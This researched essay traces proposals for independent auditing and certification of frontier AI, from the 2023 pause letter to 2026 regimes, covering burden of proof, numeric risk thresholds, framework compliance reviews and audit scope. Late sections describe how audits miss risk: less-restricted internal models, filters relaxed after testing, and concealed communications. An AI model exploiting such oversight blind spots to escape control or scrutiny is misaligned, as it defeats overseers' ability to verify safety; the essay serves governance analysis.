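# Independent auditing and certification of frontier AI: what has been proposed, from the 2023 pause letter to the regimes of 2026

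## What the pause letter asked for

An independent audit of an AI developer is an examination in which people outside the company assess its systems, practices or claims against stated criteria and report a conclusion. Calls for such audits of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the companies that build them) reached a wide public in March 2023. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest language model, about a week earlier.

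The companies did not pause. A year later, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that they had, if anything, sped up. The letter's other demand, that outsiders check the laboratories' work, has lasted longer.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter. According to their *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), they consulted AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and the heads of several AI-focused non-profits. Other signatories learned of the letter when the institute asked them to sign it. A week after publication, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the chief executives of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The institute's own count later passed 30,000. Some of the early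 names were false because the letter leaked onto social media before publication and people maliciously added others' names. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes three research scientists at DeepMind, one of the laboratories the pause would have bound.

People who signed the letter evidently held very different views of what outside experts should do, so their signatures can't all be read as support for a particular audit regime. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told them that he "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents agreed that the unchecked speed of AI development was probably a mistake and that the field needed some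 significant regulation, but differed widely on what kind. One wanted the ability to scrutinise the training data and methods of newly deployed models. Another wanted oversight committees and less public access. A few mentioned putting advanced AI under controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons, and one thought nobody could safely develop anything more powerful than GPT-4. The sample is small and self-selected, and the paper was not peer-reviewed, so the proportions mean little.

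### Three requests in one passage

The letter addresses outside scrutiny in two sentences and one list item. These contain three requests that are easy to confuse.

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter asked AI laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write and implement a shared set of safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI. It said that systems adhering to these protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and claimed legal precedent for this standard in a footnote. It gave no example of a rule, test or threshold that a protocol might contain.

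It then asked that "independent outside experts" rigorously audit and oversee the protocols. Read literally, this calls for an audit of the rules themselves, to judge whether a laboratory that followed them would produce a safe system. But the institute also wrote of systems "adhering" to the protocols, and someone would have to check that by looking at what a laboratory did. A third kind of audit would examine the finished system without reference to the rules. The text also doesn't separate the independent experts who help write the protocols from those who later audit them, so the same person could draft a rule and then audit it.

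The remaining request, two paragraphs later, was for developers to work with policymakers "in parallel" on what the institute called robust AI governance systems. These were to include at least the following: new regulators, tracking of powerful systems and large stocks of computing power, watermarking, liability for harm, public money for safety research, institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, and "a robust auditing and certification ecosystem". Such an ecosystem consists of all the organisations that make certificates possible and worth having, from the bodies that write standards to the customers who ask for proof. The *AI Certification Working Group Report 2024* (2024), from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, gives an idea of how much of it existed for AI in general a little later. Trusted certification bodies and a supply of start-ups were in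 place, but it was uncertain whether the coming AI standards were ready, market demand was weak and investment was minimal.

The protocols were to be developed and audited during the pause, but the Future of Life Institute conceded in its FAQ that the wider governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The first audits would therefore have come before there was an established auditing profession, and the institute did not say who would have done them.

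The FAQ is more definite about the pause, which would not have applied to existing products or most research. As a proxy for "more powerful than GPT-4," the institute proposed the total amount of computation used in a training run (usually shortened to "compute"), so that a pause could apply to every run above some threshold.

The institute quoted OpenAI in support of an outside check before training. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement on artificial general intelligence (AI systems generally smarter than humans), OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before starting to train future systems. The institute answered, "We agree. That point is now." Just before the quoted passage, OpenAI called it important that efforts like its own "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems", and promised more detail later that year.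 Just after it, the company asked for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, judge a model safe to release or withdraw one from use. OpenAI already supported audits before release, at least on paper, but had set no date for the review before training that the institute wanted at once.

### The basic terms

The vocabulary of auditing comes from older industries, and a child's car seat shows how the words fit together.

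An evaluation tests what a product does or, for AI, what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a manufacturer might crash-test a child car seat and measure how far the dummy's head travels. This produces a measurement but doesn't judge whether the result is good enough. In an audit, an outside party reads the test records of the manufacturer (the auditee), may repeat some of the tests, and visits the factory to check that the seats being made match the one tested. It then compares its findings with written criteria and reports a conclusion. Certification is a formal statement, by a body authorised to make it, that this model of seat meets a particular standard. Parents see it as a label on the seat. Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent enough to do the work. Without it, parents have only the certifier's reputation to go on when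 deciding whether to trust the label.

Conformity assessment is a procedure for establishing whether a product meets specified requirements. A regulator may let the manufacturer carry out the assessment and sign the declaration of conformity for some products, but require an independent body for others.

Each of these can exist without the others. A developer can publish many evaluations without ever being audited. An auditor can report findings without certifying anything, and a firm can sell certificates without being accredited.

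### From shared protocols to a certificate before release

On 12 April 2023, three weeks after the letter, the institute published *Policymaking in the Pause*, a brief for governments. The first of its seven recommendations, mandatory third-party auditing and certification, develops the letter's request into something like a scheme.

The scheme would cover any model that is general-purpose, trained on large amounts of compute, or intended for circumstances likely to affect the rights or wellbeing of individuals, communities or society. A model need meet only one of these conditions, so the scope is much wider than the letter's. It could include a modest credit-scoring model, and the institute gives credit scoring as an example of a system with obvious potential for harm. General-purpose systems, by contrast, worried the institute because they can do, or be adapted to do, tasks nobody intentionally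 trained them for, so their risks are often not evident in advance. The car seat is an easier case because it has one purpose and the crash test imitates the danger it is meant to protect against.

Third-party auditors would test each covered system on a range of benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks) for risks including weaponisation and unethical behaviour. The institute cited as examples Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, a broad test suite from Stanford, and MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark for power-seeking and ethical violations. The developer could deploy the system only after an accredited auditor had certified it. To earn the certificate, the developer would have to demonstrate that it had taken appropriate measures to mitigate risk, disclose the residual risks (those that remain after safeguards) "deemed tolerable", and handle them under established protocols for minimising harm.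 The burden of proof would lie with the developer, so an unconvinced auditor could withhold the certificate without having to prove the system dangerous.

The model for this was the conformity assessment in the European Union's AI Act, which was then a draft and has since been adopted. As the Future of Life Institute described it, the draft required a "high-risk" system to pass an assessment against harmonised standards or other common specifications before deployment, and again after any substantial modification. It required an independent third party only in some cases. The institute kept the procedure but made the third party compulsory. Its version also depended on written standards, and for advanced AI the institute could only suggest that the international standards bodies ISO, IEC and ITU might help to develop some.

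The Future of Life Institute contrasted the European draft with practice in the United States, where the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology was voluntary and left organisations free to "accept" the risks they created for society. The complaint is fair, but the certificate that the Future of Life Institute proposed would also allow some risk to remain. The developer would first have to satisfy an outside assessor and disclose the remaining risk, though the proposal did not specify to whom.

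The April brief moves the main checkpoint from development to release. The March letter called for protocols to govern design and development, and for the training of larger systems to wait until those protocols existed. The brief would instead require a particular system to be certified before release. This covers less, because a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally, or lose it to thieves, before anyone had to certify it. The institute knew about the risk of theft, since another recommendation in the brief deals with leaks and cites that of Meta's LLaMA model onto the internet in March.

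The second recommendation keeps a weaker form of the check before training. Governments would grant access to large amounts of specialised compute only after a comprehensive risk assessment, which would include a detailed plan for minimising harm and consider risks further down the supply chain. To enforce this, they would monitor data centres and have chips carry firmware that could alert regulators to unauthorised large training runs. But the institute did not require a third party to carry out or even review the assessment. It called for an accredited third party only at release, and OpenAI had already said it favoured audits at that stage.

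The wording of the standard also changes. The introduction to the brief repeats "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" as the condition for ending the pause, whereas the certificate depends on "appropriate" measures and "tolerable" remaining risks. The institute may have meant these to be equivalent, but nothing in the brief shows that they are.

The change of form makes sense because the letter needed rival companies to agree among themselves, with a government moratorium as the fallback, while the institute wrote the brief for policymakers and offered its recommendations "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call". Requiring a certificate before release suits a legislature because the requirement applies to an identifiable company and product, at a point when someone can still refuse release. Two further recommendations would support certification. One is a national AI agency, based on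 a blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek, with power to set the threshold for oversight, audit the effects of AI on people's rights and wellbeing, and act on the risks it finds. The other is strict liability, which makes the developers of general-purpose systems liable for resulting harm whether or not they were careless. The institute did not say whether a certificate would count in a developer's favour in court.

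The institute's later statements proposed different designs. *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (September 2023) called for deployment licences and a process for auditing powerful systems. Developers would obtain a licence by proving their systems "safe, secure, and ethical". In March 2024 Aguirre returned to the letter's wording, calling for shared protocols audited by independent outside experts. The *Pro Human AI Declaration*, which the institute backed in March 2026, includes the narrower demand that chatbots be tested "like drugs" before deployment, for effects such as increased suicidal ideation.

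### The questions left open

Anyone who wanted to build a regime from the letter, even with the brief in hand, would still have to decide the following.

1. How safe is safe enough? The institute used "beyond a reasonable doubt", "appropriate" and "tolerable" without attaching a measure to any of them. "Deemed tolerable" also lacks a subject. The developer, the auditor or the state could each do the deeming, with very different results.

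2. What do auditors examine, and when? The candidates are a set of rules, a company's conduct and a model, and the moment could be before training, before release or after every substantial change. The answer determines how much access auditors need. They can run many benchmarks by putting questions to a model from outside, but to learn whether a laboratory followed a development protocol they have to see inside the laboratory.

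3. Who may do the work? The letter has "independent outside experts" and the brief "accredited third-party auditors". Neither document names an accrediting body or spells out what the experts must be independent of.

4. Who pays? Neither document touches on this, although an auditor whom the auditee chooses and pays has an obvious reason to keep the client content.

5. How does evidence become a finding? Benchmarks produce scores on many scales, and a certificate is a yes or a no. Somebody needs a method for getting from one to the other, including for dangers that no benchmark covers.

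6. What follows a bad result? Under the brief a developer without a certificate may not deploy. The institute did not say what should happen to a model already in use when an auditor finds a fault in it, to a certificate that turns out to have been wrong, or to a company that releases its system anyway.

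## What "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" could mean

An auditor needs to know how safe a system has to be before deciding what evidence to collect, so this question comes before the others the pause letter left open. The Future of Life Institute's phrase, "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", combines the questions of how much risk counts as safe, how sure someone must be that the risk is that low, and who must be sure.

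### Risk, confidence and the burden of proof

Suppose the maker of a child car seat claims that its buckle will fail in fewer than one crash in a million. This claim is about the amount of risk, and somebody has to decide whether that risk is low enough to call the seat safe. It is a separate question how sure anyone can be that the claim is true. A tester who has tugged at 300 buckles without a failure has only weak evidence for it. People can be almost certain about a high risk, such as that of a seat with a known fault, and very unsure about a low one.

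The maker's engineer may also be satisfied when a parent isn't, so a rule about car seats has to specify whose doubt counts and what happens while that person is undecided. The seat stays off the shelves if the maker bears the burden of proof, but if the regulator bears it, shops can sell the seat until somebody shows it is dangerous.

Elsewhere in the letter, the Future of Life Institute wrote that laboratories should develop powerful AI only once "we are confident" that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, and that this confidence should grow with the size of a system's potential effects. A system that could do more damage would therefore need better evidence, whereas "beyond a reasonable doubt" sounds like a single fixed standard. "Manageable" is no more exact than "safe", and "we" could mean the signatories, the laboratories or everybody.

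### The standard in criminal law

In an American criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. According to *Taking Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Seriously*, an article in the legal journal Judicature, judges had long used the phrase when instructing juries, but the Supreme Court made the standard a constitutional right only in 1970. In 1975 the Court added that the prosecution must prove each element of the offence to the same standard.

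Under the jury instruction used in the District of Columbia, a reasonable doubt is one that would make a reasonable person hesitate to act in the graver matters of life. Doubts that come from imagination or guesswork do not count. The government need not prove guilt "to a mathematical or scientific certainty", so a jury may convict even if some doubt remains.

Courts don't put a number on "beyond a reasonable doubt", but researchers have been asking judges for one since around 1970, and the average has hardly changed. For *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (1971), Rita Simon and Linda Mahan wrote to 1,200 state and federal judges. About a third replied, and their answers averaged 8.9 out of 10. *Burdens of Proof* (McCauliff, 1982) surveyed all federal judges. The 171 who gave a figure averaged 90.28%, and 21 of them said 100%. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) surveyed 124 judges, nearly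 all from state trial courts, and found an average of 90.1%.

Individual answers vary widely around these averages. When Judge Jack Weinstein polled the ten judges of his federal court in New York, nine gave figures from 76% to 95% and the tenth declined to give one. Lay people tend to give lower figures. The 69 Illinois jurors in Simon and Mahan's research averaged 79%, and in a 1996 experiment that *Legal Standards By The Numbers* also covers, 480 jury-eligible adults averaged 61%.

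Some judges think it is misguided to put a number on reasonable doubt. One called it "a search for fool's gold". Another, Richard Posner, accepted that numerical probabilities help in investing, gambling and scientific research, but doubted that they would help a jury. An AI audit is closer to scientific research than to jury service, and there is some evidence that stating a standard as a number affects decisions. In a 1985 study described in the same survey article, Kagehiro and Stanton ran mock trials with students. Rewording the legal definition of the burden of proof did not change the verdicts, but raising a stated percentage produced more acquittals. Readers can also take words to mean less than the writer intended. The UN's climate panel defined "very likely" as a probability above 90%, yet people in a survey took it to mean something between 65% and 75%. An auditor who reported that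 a model was "very likely" safe should expect readers to underestimate the intended probability in the same way.

Dhami and colleagues, in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, trace the figure of about 90% to the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better to acquit ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. If a wrongful conviction is *k* times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, convicting does less expected harm than acquitting only when the probability of guilt is above *k*/(*k* + 1). When *k* is 10, that threshold is about 91%.

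The same formula works for releasing an AI system, if *k* stands for how much worse it is to release a dangerous system than to hold back a safe one. Somebody who thinks the ratio is ten to one can use the courtroom's figure. If releasing a dangerous system could kill millions of people and holding back a safe one would mean a few months' delay, the ratio might be a million to one, and the auditor would need to be 99.9999% sure the system is safe. The courtroom figure rests on a judgment about prisons and criminals, and nobody has argued that the same ratio fits AI.

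In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden of proof, so reasonable doubt frees the defendant. The Future of Life Institute's April 2023 brief places that burden on the developer, which means reasonable doubt would keep a system in the laboratory. A legislature that copied the criminal rule more literally, by making the state prove a system dangerous beyond a reasonable doubt, would create nearly the opposite regime.

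### What the courtroom figure would allow

Suppose an auditor is 95% sure that a new system is safe, meaning that its chance of causing a catastrophe is negligible. Most of the judges in those surveys would accept that as proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Suppose also that if the auditor is wrong, the system has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk of catastrophe is then 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

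The 1-in-10 figure is an assumption, but experts often give estimates of that size. In its brief, the Future of Life Institute cited a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI experts, nearly half of whom gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be as bad as human extinction. Axios, in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), reported on a study in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next five years, which could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Both sets of estimates concern AI in general, and a single flawed model might be much less dangerous, or more dangerous.

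With the 1-in-10 held fixed, the overall risk depends on the auditor's confidence as follows.

| Confidence that the system is safe | Where the figure comes from | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | Adults in the 1996 jury experiment | 1 in 26 |
| 79% | Illinois jurors, around 1970 | 1 in 48 |
| 90% | Average of the surveyed judges | 1 in 100 |
| 95% | The worked example | 1 in 200 |
| 99% | For comparison | 1 in 1,000 |
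| 99.9999% | A million-to-one ratio of harms | 1 in 10 million |

Other dangerous industries aim for far lower risks. In aviation, US Federal Aviation Administration guidance calls for any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, the risk of a given failure would take five million flight hours to reach 0.5%. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large, early release of radioactive material. A reactor at the second benchmark would take 500 years to accumulate a 0.5% risk of such a release.

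These comparisons are rough because a company decides on a release once, while a reactor runs for decades. But the AI catastrophe in the example could kill millions of people, while an air crash kills hundreds, so a consistent regulator would want the probability of the AI catastrophe to be lower.

Stuart Russell, who advised on the pause letter, argued in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) that if society accepts a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, it should accept a chance of extinction no higher than one in 100 million to one in a billion. The meltdown figure is his own and is much stricter than the American benchmarks. He called today's AI systems "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which is consistent with a present risk of about 1 in 1,000. The article also cites two chief executives' estimates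 of the chance of catastrophe, 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. If they meant extinction, both estimates would be at least ten million times higher than Russell's limit.

The risk also adds up over successive releases. If twenty systems each carried an independent 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10%. Confidence falls in a similar way when a single audit has to establish several claims. Suppose an auditor has to show that a model can't help with biological weapons, can't carry out serious cyberattacks, won't escape its operators' control and is secure against theft. If the auditor is 95% sure of each claim, and the claims are independent, the chance that all four hold is only 81%. Requiring proof of each element, as criminal courts do, would not solve this problem, because each claim would pass on its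 own.

The obvious fix is to set a very low limit on risk and require high confidence that the true risk is below it. For example, an auditor might have to be 95% sure that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below one in ten million. This is extremely demanding, because showing it by testing alone would take tens of millions of trials without a failure. Even then, if the true risk in the other 5% of cases were 1 in 100, the overall chance would be about 1 in 2,000, almost all of it from those cases. Anyone who writes such a rule therefore also has to ask how high the risk could be if the auditor is wrong.

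### Competing readings

The letter's footnote offers a milder reading. For "ample legal precedent", the Future of Life Institute cited the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". This is weak precedent because the principles are only a recommendation, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists them among efforts that many researchers consider insufficient. The legal standard also applies "reasonable" to doubt, while the OECD's text applies "unreasonable" to risk. An auditor could think it only slightly more likely than not that a system poses no unreasonable risk, which would fall far short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

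Even so, the footnote may be the best guide to what the institute meant, because it gives the acceptable level of risk, which the standard leaves out. Read with the footnote, the standard requires a developer to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Courts in negligence cases already decide which risks are unreasonable by asking what precautions a sensible person would have taken. The test also depends on circumstances, so a chatbot that recommends films need not meet the same demands as one that designs proteins. But courts usually decide what was reasonable after somebody has been hurt, and they can draw on earlier cases. An auditor of frontier AI would have to decide in advance, with few earlier cases as a guide.

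The April brief's phrase "tolerable" residual risk rightly implies that a useful system will carry some risk. The developer would have to disclose that risk, so others could dispute it. "Tolerable" also has a settled meaning in British safety regulation. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace regulator, treats a yearly chance of death above about 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable, and one below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Risks in between are tolerable only if the operator has made them as low as reasonably practicable.

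Those limits were not designed for events that could kill everyone at once. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction gives each person a one-in-a-million yearly chance of dying from it. That would be broadly acceptable by the individual measure, although it is a hundred times the higher of Russell's two limits. A tolerable level for AI would need a separate limit on deaths in a single event. Some proposals for AI use the tiers but don't give numbers for them. Scholefield and colleagues describe one by Cass-Beggs and others, under which only an international laboratory could develop systems above a "tolerable" threshold, and nobody could develop systems above an "unacceptable" threshold until adequate controls existed.

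"As low as reasonably practicable" can also serve as a standard by itself. Since a Court of Appeal decision of 1949, British law has let an employer leave a risk in place only if the money, time or trouble needed to remove it would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. An auditor can apply this test without knowing the absolute level of risk, by asking which known precautions the developer left out and why. That suits a field where people can often tell that one safeguard is better than another, but not how safe either makes the system. The standard also becomes stricter as safeguards improve. But if nobody knows how to control a system, a developer who has tried everything passes, however dangerous the system is. British regulators avoid this by combining the test with an upper limit on risk, and an AI regime would have to do the same.

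Numerical thresholds avoid vague adjectives. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, who worked on the first atomic bomb. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, Compton approved the first test after putting the chance of a runaway reaction in the atmosphere at slightly under one in three million. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* quotes Tegmark as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." He thought that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for global safety rules.

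A published number lets outsiders compare companies, check the calculations and object to the limit, but it is hard to produce. Compton's question concerned nuclear reactions that physicists could model, and there is no comparable theory of how an AI system comes to escape control. Without one, a company could end up presenting its staff's impressions as a measurement. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* relates in a footnote that Richard Feynman, a member of the commission on the 1986 Challenger disaster, accused NASA of turning engineers' subjective judgments into figures, ignoring the historical record and arriving at absurdly low estimates of risk.

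Most numerical thresholds proposed for AI measure something other than safety. Scholefield and colleagues found that most proposals for international agreements use the amount of computation in training, with suggested starting points from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. Computation is fairly easy to count and tends to rise with a model's abilities, so it can identify systems that deserve a closer look, but it doesn't show whether those systems are safe.

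Another reading weighs risk against benefit, as regulators do with medicines. A cancer drug may have side effects that nobody would accept in a headache pill. The letter contains a version of this in its condition that the effects of powerful AI be positive. A strength of this reading is that it includes the harm of holding back a useful system, which the other readings leave out. If a model would speed up medical research, delaying it by a year could lead to deaths that a standard based only on risk would not take into account.

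A patient who takes a risky drug is usually the one who hopes to benefit, and can refuse it. With a catastrophic AI risk, however, the developer and its customers would collect much of the benefit, while people who never used the system would share the danger. Some losses would also be permanent, whereas a delayed benefit may still arrive. Axios observed in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and all of those have large benefits.

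In 2025 the Future of Life Institute put forward another standard in the Statement on Superintelligence, which it announced in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories, 134,015 by the institute's count, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, defined as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. They want the prohibition to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public firmly supports building it.

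This reading is the clearest about whose doubt counts. Scientists would judge whether superintelligence can be safe, and the public would decide whether to go ahead, so a developer could not meet the test by hiring an agreeable auditor. The division makes sense because expertise in machine learning gives nobody special authority over how much danger other people should accept. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the institute's own polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo.

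The statement does not specify how broad the consensus must be, and scientists are far from agreement. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) lists Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, at 99.99% for the chance of an AI catastrophe, while Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks one is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Requiring near-unanimity could let a few determined pessimists keep the prohibition in place indefinitely, but if a large majority is enough, the remaining minority might be the people who have found the flaw. Consensus is also better suited to decisions about a whole class of technology than to audits of individual models, because no auditor could poll the world's scientists before each new model.

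### Does the standard amount to a ban?

If no audit could ever show that a system was safe beyond a reasonable doubt, requiring one would amount to asking for a ban. There is good evidence that no audit could. The British government's AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as "safe". Scholefield and colleagues agree, pointing out that small changes in how a tester words a question can alter the result considerably, and that nobody can list in advance every way in which a system might cause harm. As a panellist for the Future of Life Institute's 2024 AI Safety Index, Russell said that current work provided no "quantitative guarantee of safety", and that none seemed possible while developers built AI as "giant black boxes", according to a quotation collected by AI for Less Suffering.

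A standard that no system could meet could do harm even if it blocked nothing. If the companies had paused and then announced that their protocols made their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, a signatory who believed no such protocols could exist would have found it awkward to say so. Auditors under pressure to certify something might have applied a weaker standard while keeping the same wording.

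Those who defend the standard reply that the burden of proof belongs on the developer. Miotti and Wasil, whose proposal Scholefield and colleagues review, want companies to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", which they describe as common practice in high-risk industries. An airline cannot carry passengers on a new aircraft merely because nobody has shown that it will crash. AI companies know most about their systems and profit from them, so it is fair to make them find the evidence, and their failure to find it would hardly justify exposing everyone else to the risk. A year after its letter, the Future of Life Institute complained that even careful companies experimented until their systems were clearly dangerous and only then considered a pause.

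Questions in this field often have no known answer. The burden of proof determines who loses in those cases, but it cannot produce the missing evidence, as Miotti and Wasil concede. Ideally, they would have a developer prove that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, but they accept that nobody can do so at present. They fall back on broader risk assessments to show that risks stay below certain levels, which is much less than proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

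Jury instructions on reasonable doubt expressly stop short of requiring certainty. As McCauliff records, Judge Weinstein warned that under a 100% standard no court would ever convict anyone, and an auditor who demanded certainty would likewise certify nothing. But in the worked example, 95% confidence left a 1-in-200 chance of catastrophe. Lowering the standard to the courtroom's level might make an audit possible, but it would mean accepting a risk that no aviation regulator would accept. Present methods can't show that a dangerous system meets aviation's standard.

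Luca Righetti, another researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points to an asymmetry in tests for dangerous abilities. A model that fails such a test probably doesn't pose that danger, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because a model can answer questions about biology without being able to help an amateur build a weapon. He wants governments to look for tests convincing enough to justify stopping development, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. That puts the burden of proof back on whoever wants to stop a developer. The asymmetry also gives developers a strong case for releasing models that are plainly incapable of serious harm.

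The demanding version of the standard would therefore ban some systems and allow others, with the line falling roughly where a developer can no longer argue that its model is too weak to do serious harm. Beyond that line, the developer would need evidence that its safeguards work, or that it understands the model well enough to predict its behaviour. Wasil and others have described what such evidence might look like, but acknowledge that the research is at an early stage. Until that research matures, the critics are right that the standard stops the most capable systems. Its defenders can accept that and still argue that a delay would do less harm than a catastrophe. Whether they are right depends on the ratio of those harms, which a finding about any particular model would not settle.

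## What is examined, when, and with how much access

Evidence about whether a system is safe lies in several parts of the company that built it. A tester can ask a model how to grow a pathogen and see whether the advice is good. An auditor has to see the product's settings to find out that an engineer has switched off the filter that blocks such advice. If the engineer did this because a manager wanted to meet a launch date, the auditor will probably learn that only by talking to staff.

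### From one model to a whole company

The narrowest audit examines a single model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that at the end of 2025, outside assessors concentrated on models and other technical systems and paid little attention to how companies manage risk. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, led policy research at OpenAI and then founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent AI audits (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*).

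Testing a model can reveal a danger that every product built on it might share. If the company lets testers use a version without guardrails, they also get an idea of what a thief could do with a stolen copy. But testing the model reveals little about the risk from any one product, which also depends on the product's controls. Those controls can make a dangerous model fairly safe to offer, or make a mild one harmful if they are careless.

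A deployed system is the model plus what the company adds to it, such as standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, tools the model can use, and monitoring for abuse. The British Standards Institution (BSI) tests chatbots and similar applications at this level. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, BSI examines the finished application, so the results reflect the customer's own data, prompts and guardrails. It offers separate assessments of how a firm manages a product's risks and of the firm's AI management system as a whole. BSI does not aim these schemes specifically at frontier developers, but they show that a firm can hold a certificate for one of these things without having one for the others.

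Auditors can also check whether a company follows its own safety commitments. By May 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, which are policies on which risks they test for and what they do when a threshold is reached. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposed that an outside party check whether a company follows its framework. The paper distinguishes this compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it would keep the risks down. A company could pass a compliance review every year with a framework that would not. The audit of protocols in the pause letter would have been an adequacy review.

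Vague promises are easy to keep. OpenAI's first framework described its own risk thresholds as "speculative", and Anthropic's says that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. No reviewer could catch Anthropic breaking a promise that it may do something. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning each commitment into a list of specific controls. For example, if a company undertakes to keep its safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe enough) accurate after release, the reviewer might check five things:

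- whether two named people monitor the safety case,
- whether the on-call engineer has a procedure for escalating incidents,
- whether product managers have a system for sorting user complaints,
- whether staff review the likely threats every quarter,
- whether they meet to discuss the safety case after each release.

Each of the five questions has a yes-or-no answer, and the reviewer can test a random sample of controls for each commitment. But all five answers could be yes even if the safety case is wrong.

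How much a reviewer finds out also depends on the sources, which Homewood and colleagues sort into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how the company means to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, help to establish whether the intended processes exist. The reviewer needs operational sources, which include staff interviews and sitting in on meetings, to learn what people do in practice. Technical sources, such as system logs and the reviewer's own tests, can establish whether a safeguard works. At any tier, staff may withhold information, some because they fear retaliation and others because they worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. People who know that a reviewer will read their messages may also move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

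Homewood and colleagues offer companies three packages. In the "minimalist" one, the reviewer sees only structural sources, the company announces that a review took place, and it doesn't have to delay anything if the result is bad. Outsiders would learn almost nothing. In the "comprehensive" package, the reviewer uses all four kinds of source every twelve months, the company publishes a summary, and it delays certain actions, such as releasing a model, until it complies in key areas. The company would choose the key areas, and could decide where it falls short by selecting the findings it agrees with. That may be the most one can expect from a voluntary scheme, but it gives the company a good deal of control over what the review can stop.

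The broadest audits examine the company as a whole, which Brundage and colleagues consider the most important level. They want lead auditors to combine evidence about the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who decides what and under which pressures. Hardware is included because a large, unannounced training run may be the most dangerous thing a company is doing, and it uses a lot of chips. Understanding governance helps an auditor judge how far to trust a document, given who wrote it and what they stood to gain.

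### How a true finding can mislead

Brundage and colleagues argue for examining the whole company mainly because an auditor can be right about one part and still give a false idea of the company's risk. They call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it.

Portfolio blindness comes from auditing a company's most visible or best-behaved system. An auditor might correctly find that the public chatbot refuses dangerous requests, while the company's engineers use an internal version that refuses much less and has permission to change the company's own code. Anyone who took the finding as a verdict on the whole company would miss the riskier system.

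Configuration drift means the system changes while the model stays the same. An auditor might test a model in March with no tools attached. In April the product team lets it run programs on a user's computer, and in May somebody relaxes a filter because customers complained about refusals. The model's weights (the numbers from training that determine its behaviour) are the same, so its name and version may not change, even though the March result no longer describes the product.

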